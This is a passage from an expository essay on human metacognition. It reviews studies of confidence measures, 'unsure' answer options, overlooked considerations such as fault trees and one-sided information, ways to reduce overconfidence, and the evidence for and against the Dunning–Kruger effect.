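The M-ratio's larger weakness is that people's scores change from day to day. When 70 people did the same task on six days, the M-ratio's test-retest reliability (where 1 means perfect agreement) was 0.23 with 100 trials a day and 0.42 with 400. The reliability of average confidence was above 0.86. Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as a default because no other measure was clearly better, but he advises researchers who compare individuals to collect at least 400 trials from each.

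The six data sets are also limited to visual tasks with two possible answers. Asking each participant 400 questions about capital cities would be impractical, so most of what psychologists know about memory for facts is still based on gamma and related measures.

### Does good monitoring in one domain carry over to another?

Monitoring may not be a single ability, because people who know which of their visual judgments to trust don't always know which of their memories to trust. *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2023) reports that people's metacognitive efficiency correlates across domains when researchers control for performance, but that the correlations are often weak and vary from study to study. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* (Lee, Ruby and colleagues, 2018) found that the link between vision and memory depended on the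 kind of task people did in each.

Unreliable measures may partly explain why people's monitoring scores correlate weakly across domains. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.42, their scores will correlate at no more than about 0.42, even if people monitor equally well in both domains. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that the abilities are separate. A strong correlation would not prove that they are the same ability either, because people may use confidence scales in similar ways on both tasks.

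Brain studies suggest that monitoring perception and monitoring memory are at least partly separate abilities. Fleming cites one study in which damage to the foremost part of the brain impaired people's monitoring of what they saw but not of what they remembered, and another in which magnetic stimulation of an area further back impaired their monitoring of memory but not of perception.

General confidence carries over better than resolution, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. People who are very sure of themselves on one task tend to be very sure on others, and to stay that way from session to session. So if a colleague sounds certain about everything, that certainty probably reflects a lasting trait and is little help in deciding which of their statements to check.

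### Does an "unsure" option help?

To measure calibration, researchers need to know the right answer, and many statements have no agreed answer. People disagree about whether chess is a sport, and the same person may say yes this week and no the next. Hampton and colleagues therefore measured consistency instead, asking whether people would contradict themselves less often if they could say they were unsure.

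If people can recognise the statements they don't know about, an "unsure" option should make their remaining answers more stable, because they can set those statements aside both times. But perhaps people just judge whether the evidence for a statement reaches some threshold. The option would then give them a stricter threshold without making it any easier to tell which side of it a statement falls on. Hampton and colleagues compare this to a jury, which finds it no easier to decide whether guilt is beyond reasonable doubt than to decide which side has the better case.

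Thirty-two students in Experiment 1 judged 150 statements, then judged them again a week later without advance warning. A third of the statements were general knowledge ("The Uruguayan flag has red in it"), a third were about categories ("An olive is a fruit"), and a third were about the students' own lives ("I have read parts of Homer's Iliad"). Half of the students could answer only true or false. The others could say that they were 100% sure a statement was true, 100% sure it was false, or not 100% sure either way.

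Students are less likely to repeat an answer by chance when they have three options than when they have two. To compare the two formats fairly, Hampton and colleagues measured how consistently students separated "sure it's true" from the other two answers, did the same for "sure it's false", and averaged the results.

| Type of statement | Consistency, true or false only | Consistency with "unsure" option | "Unsure" answers repeated a week later |
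|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 82% | 90% | 81% |
| Categories | 82% | 81% | 54% |
| Own life | 88% | 86% | 53% |

The option helped only with general knowledge. Students who were unsure about the Uruguayan flag were usually still unsure a week later, but roughly half of those unsure about an olive had made up their minds.

Part of the gain in consistency arises because students who could say they were unsure answered "sure it's true" to only 24% of the general-knowledge statements, and a rarely given answer produces more agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance, still rises from 0.64 to about 0.71 for general knowledge when students can say they are unsure, but it falls from 0.64 to about 0.57 for categories. These kappa values are calculated from the rounded percentages in the paper.

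Three further experiments gave the same pattern:

- Experiment 2 tested categories alone, with 132 items and 62 students who came back after two weeks. Consistency was 83.2% without a "maybe" option and 83.6% with it. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of even one percentage point.
- Experiment 3 used new general-knowledge statements, along with moral and religious beliefs and personal aspirations. The option again helped only with general knowledge, and this held after Hampton and colleagues allowed for how common each answer was. Students repeated 91% of their "unsure" answers about general knowledge, 77% of those about beliefs and 58% of those about aspirations.
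- In Experiment 4, 40 students used one scale with four answers, from "100% sure it's true" to "100% sure it's false". For general knowledge, they were more consistent about whether they were certain than about whether a statement was true. For categories and for likes and dislikes, there was no such difference.

Students sometimes went from being 100% sure that a statement was true to being 100% sure that it was false, or the reverse. Depending on the experiment, they did this on 4% to 7% of the category judgments and 1% to 3% of the general-knowledge ones.

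Hampton and colleagues build on Glucksberg and McCloskey's two stages to explain the difference. Someone who knows nothing about the Uruguayan flag finds nothing relevant in memory, so they say "unsure" and do the same a week later. Someone judging whether an olive is a fruit, or whether they would like to meet the Queen, always finds something relevant to consider. What comes to mind and how much it seems to matter vary from week to week, so the answer does too.

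Their second explanation concerns people's own lives. A student who can't remember ever being on a bus when it broke down will make a lack-of-knowledge inference, conclude that it never happened, and answer "false", whereas a blank about the flag leads to a stable "unsure". By assuming epistemic closure, the student forms a belief about something they could have recognized they didn't know.

The account makes predictions that the paper does not test. People should give the same "unsure" answer each time they are asked about something they have never heard of, such as whether euglena is an animal, or something they would not expect to remember, such as whether they wore a blue shirt on 11 November 2004. Two unpublished studies that the paper mentions fit these predictions. Having an "unsure" option made people's answers more consistent about the meanings of unfamiliar words and about the events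 in a short video.

Hampton and colleagues admit that they had no systematic way to sample statements about people's lives and wishes, so their results for these statements are less secure than those for categories. Their first general-knowledge list also contained some very odd items, including "Music is something edible delivered in boxes". The second list, used in Experiment 3, was more ordinary and gave a similar result.

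They call the missing benefit the "Rumsfeld effect", after the US defence secretary who made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous. The name doesn't quite fit, because a student who says "maybe" about olives is aware of being unsure. The student just doesn't seem to know how easily that "maybe", or a confident "definitely", could have been different on another day.

### Leaving answers out

Outside experiments, people can usually keep quiet when they are unsure. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith studied how this affects accuracy in the 1990s. In their procedure, as Fraundorf and colleagues describe it, people first answer general-knowledge questions for money, losing some for each wrong answer but none for skipping a question. Then they go through the questions again and have to answer every one. The answers they had withheld turn out to be wrong much more often than the ones they had volunteered,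 so they chose well which answers to withhold.

The drawback is that people also withhold some answers that would have been right. Figures in *Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks*, by Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues, show the size of this trade-off. Students learned pairs of unrelated words, then saw the first word of each pair and either picked its partner from three options or said "don't know". In one experiment, they said "don't know" for 35% of the ordinary pairs and picked the right word for 54%. Of the answers they gave, 83% were right.

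If they had answered the rest by pure guesswork, they would have got about 66% right overall. Leaving those questions out raised their accuracy to 83%, but lost them about 12 right answers per 100 questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does. A witness in court should probably leave out answers that would be guesses, but a student in an exam with no penalty for errors should answer every question.

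The decision to withhold an answer is open to the same illusions as the feeling of knowing. Before the students learned the pairs, Hanczakowski and colleagues had them rate the pleasantness of various words, including the first words of half the pairs. This made those words more familiar without teaching the students anything about the words paired with them. The familiarity made the students more willing to answer in the later test, where they said "don't know" to 29% of these pairs, compared with 35% of the others.

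Koriat and Goldsmith also found that withholding did much less for accuracy on deceptive questions, where people's resolution is poor.

A milder alternative is to give a vaguer answer. Someone unsure that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 can say that it fell between 1985 and 1995. Fraundorf and colleagues report that people choose how precise to be with some success. People are less good at seeking help. They are more likely to look something up or consult someone when they are less confident, but sometimes they do neither even when their confidence is low, perhaps because seeking help takes time or they fear looking ignorant.

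### Can people learn to do better?

Alpert and Raiffa showed people how often their ranges had missed, explained the problem, and gave them a new set of questions. The 98% ranges missed 34% of the true values before this training and 19% afterwards, which is still more than nine times the 2% they should have missed. It isn't clear that people had learned anything about their own ignorance, because they could have improved their scores just by making every range wider.

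Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested whether feedback can improve resolution and whether the improvement transfers to other tasks. Over eight sessions, 61 people made difficult visual judgments. One group got feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and the other got feedback only on whether their judgments were right. The first group's calibration and metacognitive efficiency improved, and the gain in calibration extended to a memory task they had not trained on.

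Fleming cites later work by Rouy and colleagues (2022) which suggests that the training mainly changed how people used the confidence scale, without giving them a better sense of when they were right. Such a change could easily carry over to a memory task with a similar scale, so the result may not show that monitoring draws on a general ability. The change would still help others in a meeting judge how seriously to take what you say, but it would not help you decide which of your own beliefs to check.

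Delay has a clearer effect on resolution. In a typical study, people learn items such as word pairs and judge how likely they are to remember each one in a later test. In a meta-analysis by Rhodes and Tauber (2011), which Fraundorf and colleagues summarise, these judgments correlated with later memory at 0.42 when people made them immediately after studying an item and at 0.75 when they waited. If these correlations are gammas, people rate an item they will remember above one they will forget about 71% of the time when they judge immediately and 88% of the time after a delay, excluding ties.

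The usual explanation is that an item you have just studied is still in mind, so it feels as if you will remember it. After a few minutes you have to retrieve it, as you will in the test, and whether you succeed is a good clue to whether you will remember it then. These correlations measure only resolution, so someone who waits before judging may rank the items correctly and still expect too high a score.

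In 1992 Barbara Spellman and Robert Bjork suggested that the delay may improve memory as well as judgment. When people manage to recall an item after a delay, the practice makes them more likely to recall it in the test, while items they fail to recall get no such practice. If so, the judgments predict the test so well partly because making them affects what people remember.

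## Why do people overlook considerations they have not thought of?

People notice a gap when they try to recall a word and fail, but they usually don't notice when they leave an important consideration out of a decision, because they were not looking for it. They base their confidence on the considerations they did think of.

The 1977 study that found people too certain of their answers also included questions about causes of death. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that 30% of the participants in one experiment gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that more Americans die by homicide than by suicide. Suicide was more common, with about 24,600 deaths a year to 18,900. Participants may have judged by how easily they could recall homicides. In alternate months of one year, a newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, reported 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide. Readers who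 relied on the stories they remembered would have had plenty of evidence of homicides, but nothing to alert them to the suicides the paper had left out.

Missing evidence should make people less confident even if they have no idea which way it would point. Suppose Joan is choosing between two flats, and five equally important facts decide which is better. Each fact is as likely to favour one flat as the other. Joan knows two of the facts, and both favour the first flat. If she considers only those two, she will be certain that the first flat is better. If she remembers that there are three others, she will see that the second flat could still win if all three favour it. The probability of that is 1 in 8, so she should be about 88% confident in the first flat. If nine facts mattered instead of five, she should be only about 77% confident. She knows the same two facts in both cases, so she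 cannot tell from them how many others there are.

Psychologists have more often blamed overconfidence on biased weighing of the evidence people have than on considerations they overlook. For example, Joan may know that the first flat is noisy but give the noise too little weight because she already prefers that flat. She would also be too confident if she had never thought of the noise, but then she could not correct the error by reconsidering it.

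### A car that will not start

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published an experiment on what people do when somebody else leaves things out. They used a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants saw the full tree, and others saw one with three of the main branches missing. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. The instructions warned everyone that the main branches probably did not cover every possibility.

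People who saw the full tree attributed a combined 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. If those three branches are missing, "other" should rise to 46.8%. The table shows how much it rose in each version of the experiment.

| Who saw the tree, and which branches were missing | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | What it should have been |
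|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Lay people: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, participants assigned only about a sixth of the missing 39 points to "other" and most of the rest to the branches they could still see. Their average estimate for the battery, for example, was 43%, compared with 26% among those who saw the full tree. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

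The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while lay people who saw the same pruned tree moved 16%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh given this difference. The comparison is rough because there were only 29 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later also reported that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

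*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* found that the most general reason participants kept "other" small was that the missing causes did not come to mind. It also tested two other explanations. Participants might have assumed that whoever drew the tree would have included any common cause, but this explained none of the effect. They might also have classified the causes differently when a branch was missing, for instance by counting a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. This explained some of the effect when the designers could not avoid unclear categories.

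So participants seem to have assumed that if there were another common reason for a car not to start, they would have thought of it, which is a kind of epistemic closure about their own imagination. Engineers have made similar mistakes with more serious consequences. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five supposedly independent emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, but their electrical cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five.

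### Half the facts about a school

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) describe how people assume that they have enough information to understand a situation, without asking what they might be missing. In their example, a driver waiting behind another car at a stop sign thinks the road is clear and honks, then sees a mother pushing a pram across the junction. Both drivers would stop for a pedestrian, but the one behind honked because the pram was out of view.

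In one experiment, 1,261 Americans read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up, then recommended whether the school should merge with another or stay separate. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and only one side's arguments.

People who had read one side rated their information as adequate just as often and as strongly as the control group did. The difference between the average ratings was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error of about 0.02. They also felt just as competent to decide. But about 88% of those who had read only the arguments for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of the control group and 23% of those who had read only the arguments against. All three groups expected most other people to agree with them. People who had read one side were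 also more confident in their recommendation than the control group, at 71 compared with 65 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Half of the people who had read one side then read a second article with the arguments they had missed. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that these people would mostly stick to their first recommendation, and about two-thirds of them did. But enough changed their minds that 52% now recommended merging, which is close to the control group's 55%. Their confidence also fell, from 71 to 67. The illusion was easy to correct here, perhaps because nobody had strong opinions about an invented school. In a well-known 1979 experiment on capital punishment, by contrast, people on both sides held to their views after reading mixed evidence. (People who hear only one side for years, from sources they trust, are a harder case, and a later section discusses them.)

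One objection is that participants could not have known that the researchers had withheld anything, so it is unsurprising that they did not notice. Gehlbach and colleagues accept this, but reply that people outside the laboratory are often in the same position. The reply is fair, although it makes "illusion" a strong word for what may be a reasonable assumption about a newspaper article. Participants did have one clue, because all the arguments they read supported the same side, and few decisions that trouble a school board are so one-sided. They also did not think they knew everything. On average, all the groups reported a moderate number of remaining questions, and most people were curious to read a second article.

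The experiment replicated a smaller one by the same researchers, using a larger and more diverse sample, and the results were similar. Both versions asked about merging two schools, so they cannot show how strong the effect is for other topics.

### Asking for reasons against, or for what is missing

If overconfidence comes from biased weighing, asking people for reasons against their answer should reduce it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested this with two-choice general-knowledge questions. In their first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the usual way, then answered ten more after listing every reason they could think of for and against each answer. Their average overconfidence fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8.

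In a second experiment, participants gave fewer reasons. Giving one reason for their answer barely changed people's overconfidence (9.8 points without it and 9.4 with it), presumably because they were already thinking of such reasons. Overconfidence fell from 7.4 points to 5.2 when they gave one reason against their answer. This drop was not statistically significant, but a broader measure of calibration improved reliably. People seemed to find opposing reasons harder to produce, and the researchers excluded eleven participants who had written mostly supporting reasons instead.

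Koriat and colleagues concluded that people neglect evidence that contradicts their answer. But people who give a contradicting reason only when asked may not have thought of it before, or may have thought of it and discounted it, and the experiments do not cleanly separate these two explanations. They also leave out a third, that people overlook facts they do not know.

Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) studied that possibility directly in *Known Unknowns*. In their first study, 134 students answered ten questions and, for three of the questions, listed their reasons for being more or less confident. Asked whether Andrew Jackson or Franklin Pierce was president first, one student wrote that Jackson was known as one of the best presidents and that the best ones came first. Another admitted not knowing much about Jackson. The students later rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each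 reason concerned something they did not know.

Most students listed more known than unknown things. For each extra point on the scale of how much was unknown, their confidence was about 3 percentage points lower and their overconfidence about 4 points lower. Two people who did not know the hypothesis also rated how strongly each student's reasons supported the chosen answer. This balance of evidence explained only 2% of the differences in confidence between students. Adding the ratings of how much was unknown raised the figure to 15%. This somewhat supports the idea that biased weighing is not the full explanation, but the students who mentioned unknowns may have done so because they already felt unsure.

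In the other two studies, participants therefore received instructions on what to think about. Some had to "consider the unknowns" by writing down two missing facts that would help them choose. For a question about which country had the highest life expectancy, one participant asked what economic conditions were like in Greece. Others had to "consider the alternative" by writing down two reasons in favour of an answer they had rejected.

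In Study 2, 254 people at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered eight questions with four options each. In Study 3, 250 people from an online panel answered ten questions with two options each, then ten more with one of the two prompts.

| | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 2:** no prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Considered the alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
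| Considered the unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| **Study 3:** before considering the alternative | 68.0% | 63.5% | 4.5 points |
| After | 66.0% | 62.6% | 3.4 points |
| **Study 3:** before considering the unknowns | 67.8% | 62.3% | 5.5 points |
| After | 62.8% | 62.0% | 0.8 points |

In Study 2, people prompted to consider the alternative were no less confident, but they got more answers right, probably because some found a better answer and switched to it. Considering the unknowns gives people no reason to switch, but it lowered their confidence by about 4 points. The rest of that group's drop in overconfidence came from a rise in accuracy that could easily have been chance.

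Study 3 is the better test because the researchers drew the questions at random from a pool of 778,169, so they could not have favoured questions with surprising answers. Considering the unknowns lowered confidence more than considering the alternative did. It also removed almost all the overconfidence, though the two prompts did not differ statistically significantly on that measure. Everyone answered the questions without a prompt first, so practice or boredom may have contributed to the changes under both prompts.

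Walters and colleagues suggest that considering the unknowns might also help when people have to give a range, but they did not test this. People are especially overconfident when they give ranges. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If their ranges had been well calibrated and their errors independent, this would have happened less than 1% of the time. An engineer can list what they do not know about the clay even though a range has no single alternative to consider.

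### Unknowns that a prompt cannot reach

People can list an unknown only if they can think of it. Walters and colleagues give the example of an intelligence analyst in 2003 judging whether Iraq has nuclear weapons. An analyst who knows that such weapons need enriched uranium may forget to ask whether Iraq has any. This unknown is *retrievable*, because a prompt to consider the unknowns can remind the analyst of it. Somebody who has never heard of enriched uranium cannot list this unknown however long they try, so for them it is *unretrievable*.

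A consideration that someone knows but fails to recall and one they never learned are both unknown unknowns until somebody raises them. A prompt might help parents who once read about the danger of blind cords but did not think of it while checking the house. It would not help parents who had never heard of the danger. They could correctly write that there may be other dangers they don't know about, but they would not know which room to check.

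The method should therefore work best for people who know a subject well enough to see what they are missing. Walters and colleagues predict this, but their studies did not compare experts with novices. The exercise might even mislead novices. If people judge what they know by how easily things come to mind, someone who struggles to name two unknowns could conclude that there is little left to find out.

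The prompt could also lower confidence that was justified. To check this, Walters and colleagues divided the nine topics in Study 3 by how overconfident people were about them without a prompt. They used the answers of the group that would later consider the alternative, so that chance errors in the other group's answers would not distort the result. In the four topics where people were overconfident, such as the calories in food and drink, considering the unknowns reduced overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. In the other five, such as the populations of US states, people were already underconfident, and their underconfidence rose from 2.6 points to 3.9.

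Walters and colleagues conclude that the method lowers confidence only where it is too high, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. The difference between the two kinds of subject narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.063), and in the five subjects where people had not been overconfident, the results are compatible with a drop in confidence of up to about 6 points. In an exam that takes off a mark for each wrong answer, such a drop could take a student from a justified 55% confidence to 49%, so they would leave blank a question they should have answered.

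The studies also measured average overconfidence, not resolution (how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones). In Study 3, people could have achieved almost the same improvement by lowering their confidence in every answer by 5 points.

When people cannot retrieve a missing consideration themselves, they need an outside source to supply it, as the second article about the school did. A checklist can also do this. For example, a person who sees the full fault tree will consider the ignition system without having to think of it. But no checklist is complete, and the people who saw the pruned trees paid too little attention to what was left out.

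## Are the least skilled people the least aware of it?

People need some knowledge of a subject to see what they are missing. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued more broadly that in many subjects, the skill people need to give a good answer is the same skill they need to recognise one. For example, you have to know the rules of grammar both to write a grammatical sentence and to check it. Someone who does not know them carries a "dual burden", because they make mistakes and cannot tell that they have made them.

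Kruger and Dunning illustrate this with McArthur Wheeler, who robbed two Pittsburgh banks in 1995 without a disguise and was astonished when police showed him the camera footage. He had put lemon juice on his face, apparently believing it would make him invisible to cameras.

Kruger and Dunning did not expect unskilled people to overestimate themselves in every domain. Bad golfers know enough about the game to see when a shot has gone wrong. People also need some idea of an answer before they can overrate it, so hardly anyone overestimates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs.

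The name "Dunning–Kruger effect" now covers three different claims:

- People who do badly overestimate themselves more than people who do well.
- People who do badly are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.
- People who do badly are the most confident of all.

Kruger and Dunning argued that low performers overestimate themselves because they cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The idea that low performers are the most confident of all comes mainly from popular accounts, although Kruger and Dunning quote Darwin's remark that ignorance "more frequently begets confidence than does knowledge".

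### Jokes, logic and grammar

Kruger and Dunning ran four studies with undergraduates at Cornell University. In the first, students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and scored higher the more closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The other three used tests of logic and grammar. Students also estimated their percentile, the percentage of other students they had outscored. The table shows the averages for the lowest-scoring quarter of students.

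| Test | Students in the study | True percentile | Estimated percentile | Answers right | Answers they thought were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 65 | 12 | 58 | – | – |
| Logic | 45 | 12 | 62 | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 of 20 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 of 20 |
| Logic (card problems) | 140 | 13 | 53 | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 of 10 |

(For the jokes, students estimated their general ability to tell what is funny, not their score.)

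Students in the top quarter made the opposite mistake. On the grammar test, they were in the 89th percentile on average and placed themselves in the 70th.

A few weeks later, Kruger and Dunning invited the bottom and top quarters of the grammar group back to grade five other students' tests. The grades the top students gave correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. After seeing these tests, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom students did not lower theirs. Kruger and Dunning concluded that the top students had misjudged other people, by assuming that everyone found the test as easy as they did, while the bottom students had misjudged themselves.

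The card problems provided the most direct test. In one, students saw four cards, marked A, 7, B and 4, and were given the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other. They had to say which cards to turn over to check the rule. The answer is A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break it. After the test, half of the students had a short lesson on such problems. All the students then reviewed their own answers and marked the ones they thought were right.

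The lesson made the bottom quarter much better at judging their own answers. The 19 who took the lesson accurately marked an average of 9.3 of their 10 answers, compared with 3.5 for the 18 who did not. Before the lesson, those 19 thought that 5.3 of their answers were right, and afterward they thought that 1.0 were. They also lowered their estimated percentile from 51 to 32, which was still too high.

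This shows that people who learn how to solve a problem can recognise their earlier mistakes, just as someone who learns that the capital of Australia is Canberra can mark "Sydney" wrong. It is weaker evidence about why the students had overestimated themselves. Kruger and Dunning report that students who marked their own answers less accurately also overestimated themselves more, and they treat accurate marking as the skill that explains good self-assessment. But a student who got nothing right and thought six answers were right must have marked those six inaccurately and the rest accurately. For students with such low scores, marking inaccurately is almost the same thing as overestimating, so it cannot explain much of the overestimation.

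### The same graph with equal insight

Kruger and Dunning's famous graph sorts people into quarters by test score and plots each quarter's average score beside its average self-estimate. The scores rise steeply from the lowest quarter to the highest, while the self-estimates are nearly flat. A graph like this can arise even if people at every skill level judge their own performance equally well.

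Suppose a large group of people take a test. Each person's hunch about their percentile is a random number between 38 and 97. The average hunch is 67.5, because people generally like to think they are above average. Their actual performance also has some influence, so each person's estimate moves one-tenth of the way from their hunch towards their true percentile. Someone with a hunch of 70 and a true percentile of 10 would estimate 64. The group's averages are as follows.

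| Quarter, by score | True percentile | Estimated percentile | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 62 | +49.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | 64.5 | +27 |
| Third | 62.5 | 67 | +4.5 |
| Top | 87.5 | 69.5 | −18 |

Kruger and Dunning's logic students gave almost the same figures. On average, those in the bottom quarter were in the 12th percentile and estimated they were in the 62nd, while those in the top quarter were in the 86th and estimated the 68th. In the invented group, the correlation between true and estimated percentiles is about 0.19, the same as Kruger and Dunning found for grammar. Yet everyone in the invented group has equal insight, since their hunches are equally random and they all correct them by the same fraction.

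The near-flat line is an example of regression to the mean. When two measures correlate weakly, people who are extreme on one tend to be closer to average on the other. Kruger and Dunning foresaw this objection and replied that regression alone would make the top quarter misjudge themselves as much as the bottom quarter, but in their data the bottom quarter misjudged themselves by much more.

Krueger and Mueller answered in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) that the general tendency to rate oneself above average accounts for the difference. (Krueger and Kruger are different psychologists.) In the invented group, if the average hunch were 50 instead of 67.5, the bottom quarter would say 46 and the top quarter 54, and both would be wrong by about 34 points. In their own replication, Krueger and Mueller found that the errors became symmetrical once they statistically removed either regression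 or the above-average tendency. They found no evidence that any of several other variables they measured explained the errors.

The tendency is easy to find. In a German survey of 2,022 people, reported in *Do opinion leaders know more?* (2026), about 70% thought they had answered more questions about agriculture correctly than half the population.

In 2006, Burson, Larrick and Klayman offered a more general version of the argument, the noise-plus-bias account. It holds that people have only a vague sense of how they did, and that their estimates tend towards a default that may be too high or too low. If a task feels so hard that people assume they did worse than others, the graph should reverse, and the most skilled people should look the least aware. With an average hunch of 32.5 in the invented group, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by only 18 points, while the top quarter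 would underestimate themselves by 49.5.

Others made a similar point with simulated data. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) describes how Ackerman and colleagues, and later Nuhfer and colleagues, produced such graphs from random numbers. Nuhfer and colleagues, writing in 2016 and 2017, also blamed the convention of plotting averages for each quarter of participants, which hides how much individuals differ.

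Magnus and Peresetsky asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their exam grades, with a bonus point for coming within three marks. Weaker students tended to predict too high and stronger students too low, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between years. Magnus and Peresetsky conclude that the limits of the scale explain the whole pattern, because a student who deserves 95 out of 100 can guess far too low but not far too high. But to match the stronger students' predictions closely, they had to assume random errors of about 30 marks, although the gaps between predictions and grades had a standard deviation of only 13. The limits of the scale probably contribute to the pattern but are unlikely to explain all of it.

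Percentiles also make the problem look larger. People in the bottom quarter outscore only 12.5% of the others on average, so even a modest self-estimate will be far too high (Fortune, 2023). In Kruger and Dunning's logic study, the bottom quarter overestimated their rank by 50 percentile points, but their number of right answers by 4.6 out of 20, or 23 percentage points.

People can overestimate themselves even if the effect is a statistical artefact, as critics often call it. In the invented group, people in the bottom quarter place themselves about 50 points too high, and one who relies on that estimate when applying for a job may regret it. But the graph doesn't show that they know themselves less well than other people do.

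### Do low scorers overestimate themselves more?

Some of the overestimation on the graph is not real. Suppose a student normally beats 30% of the class and says so, but has an unlucky day and beats only 15%. The graph will both rank this student lower and show a 15-point overestimate, although the student judged their own ability correctly. *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, from the British Psychological Society, calls this "double dipping" because researchers use the same score to rank people and to calculate how wrong their estimates were.

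Researchers can avoid this problem by ranking people on one set of questions and calculating their errors on another. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) did this in *Skill and self-knowledge* with 151 current or former university students. Participants first solved 48 puzzles, choosing the missing piece of a pattern from two options, then solved 90 more and estimated how well they had done on those. Those who had done worse on the first set still overestimated themselves more on the second, which luck on a single test cannot explain. The correlation between skill and overestimation was −0.57 when participants estimated their rank and −0.43 when they estimated their score.

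Dunning makes much the same point in The Psychologist, replying to critics that the effect shrinks but does not disappear when researchers correct for unreliable tests. He is right, but the correction answers only half of the objection. The invented group's scores contain no luck, yet its graph looks the same as Kruger and Dunning's. To support the dual-burden account, researchers have to show that low scorers' estimates are worse than they would be if low and high scorers had equal insight.

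In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed two ways to check, which Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022), in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, explain. Instead of dividing people into quarters, researchers plot each person's self-estimate against their measured ability and fit a line. If less able people have less insight, two things should happen:

- Their self-estimates should be more scattered around the line.
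- The line should be flatter at the low end, because differences in ability there make less difference to what people say about themselves.

The invented group would show neither, because its line is straight and its scatter is even. Gignac and Zajenkowski measured intelligence in a sample of the general public and found essentially the same thing, a straight line with no significant change in scatter. Yet the same data did show the Dunning–Kruger pattern when graphed by quarters in the usual way.

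Hofer and colleagues repeated the comparison with 281 people, mostly university students. The usual method indicated a Dunning–Kruger effect for general, verbal and spatial intelligence. The new tests gave some support for the effect only in verbal intelligence. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* adds creative ability to the doubtful cases.

The best evidence for Kruger and Dunning comes from a much larger replication. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021), gave the original grammar questions to 3,515 people online and the original logic questions to 3,543. They then compared two models of how people estimate their own scores. In both, people start with a belief about their ability and revise it according to how many answers they think they got right. But they misjudge some fraction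 of their answers, ε, taking right ones for wrong or wrong ones for right. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, then:

P(thinking that the answer is right) = (1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*)

Suppose everyone misjudges whether they are right on 40% of their answers. Someone who gets 6 out of 20 questions right will think they got about 9 right, and someone who gets 16 right will think they got about 11. Low scorers overestimate themselves here because they have more wrong answers to mistake for right ones, even though they misjudge the same share of their answers as everyone else.

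In the first model, ε is the same for everyone, while in the second, which represents the dual burden, it falls as scores rise. The second model fitted both sets of data better, and with so many participants the statistical evidence for it was strong. Dunning cites this result in his reply.

The difference was small, though. In the best-fitting version of the model, people who got every grammar question wrong misjudged 45% of their answers, and people with full marks misjudged 35%. On the logic test, the figures were 50% and 35%. Letting ε vary with the score reduced the model's squared errors by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic, and when Jansen and colleagues plotted their results by quarters, the two models were hard to tell apart. The dual burden may be real, but it explains very little of the famous graph.

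Later work mostly agrees. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, conclude from recent studies, including one by Gignac in 2024, that any extra miscalibration among low performers is negligible in practice and affects only a few extreme cases. A critic writing for Social Science Space reports that nearly 80% of unskilled students judged their scores fairly well and 3.9% significantly underestimated them, which leaves about one in six who were much too optimistic.

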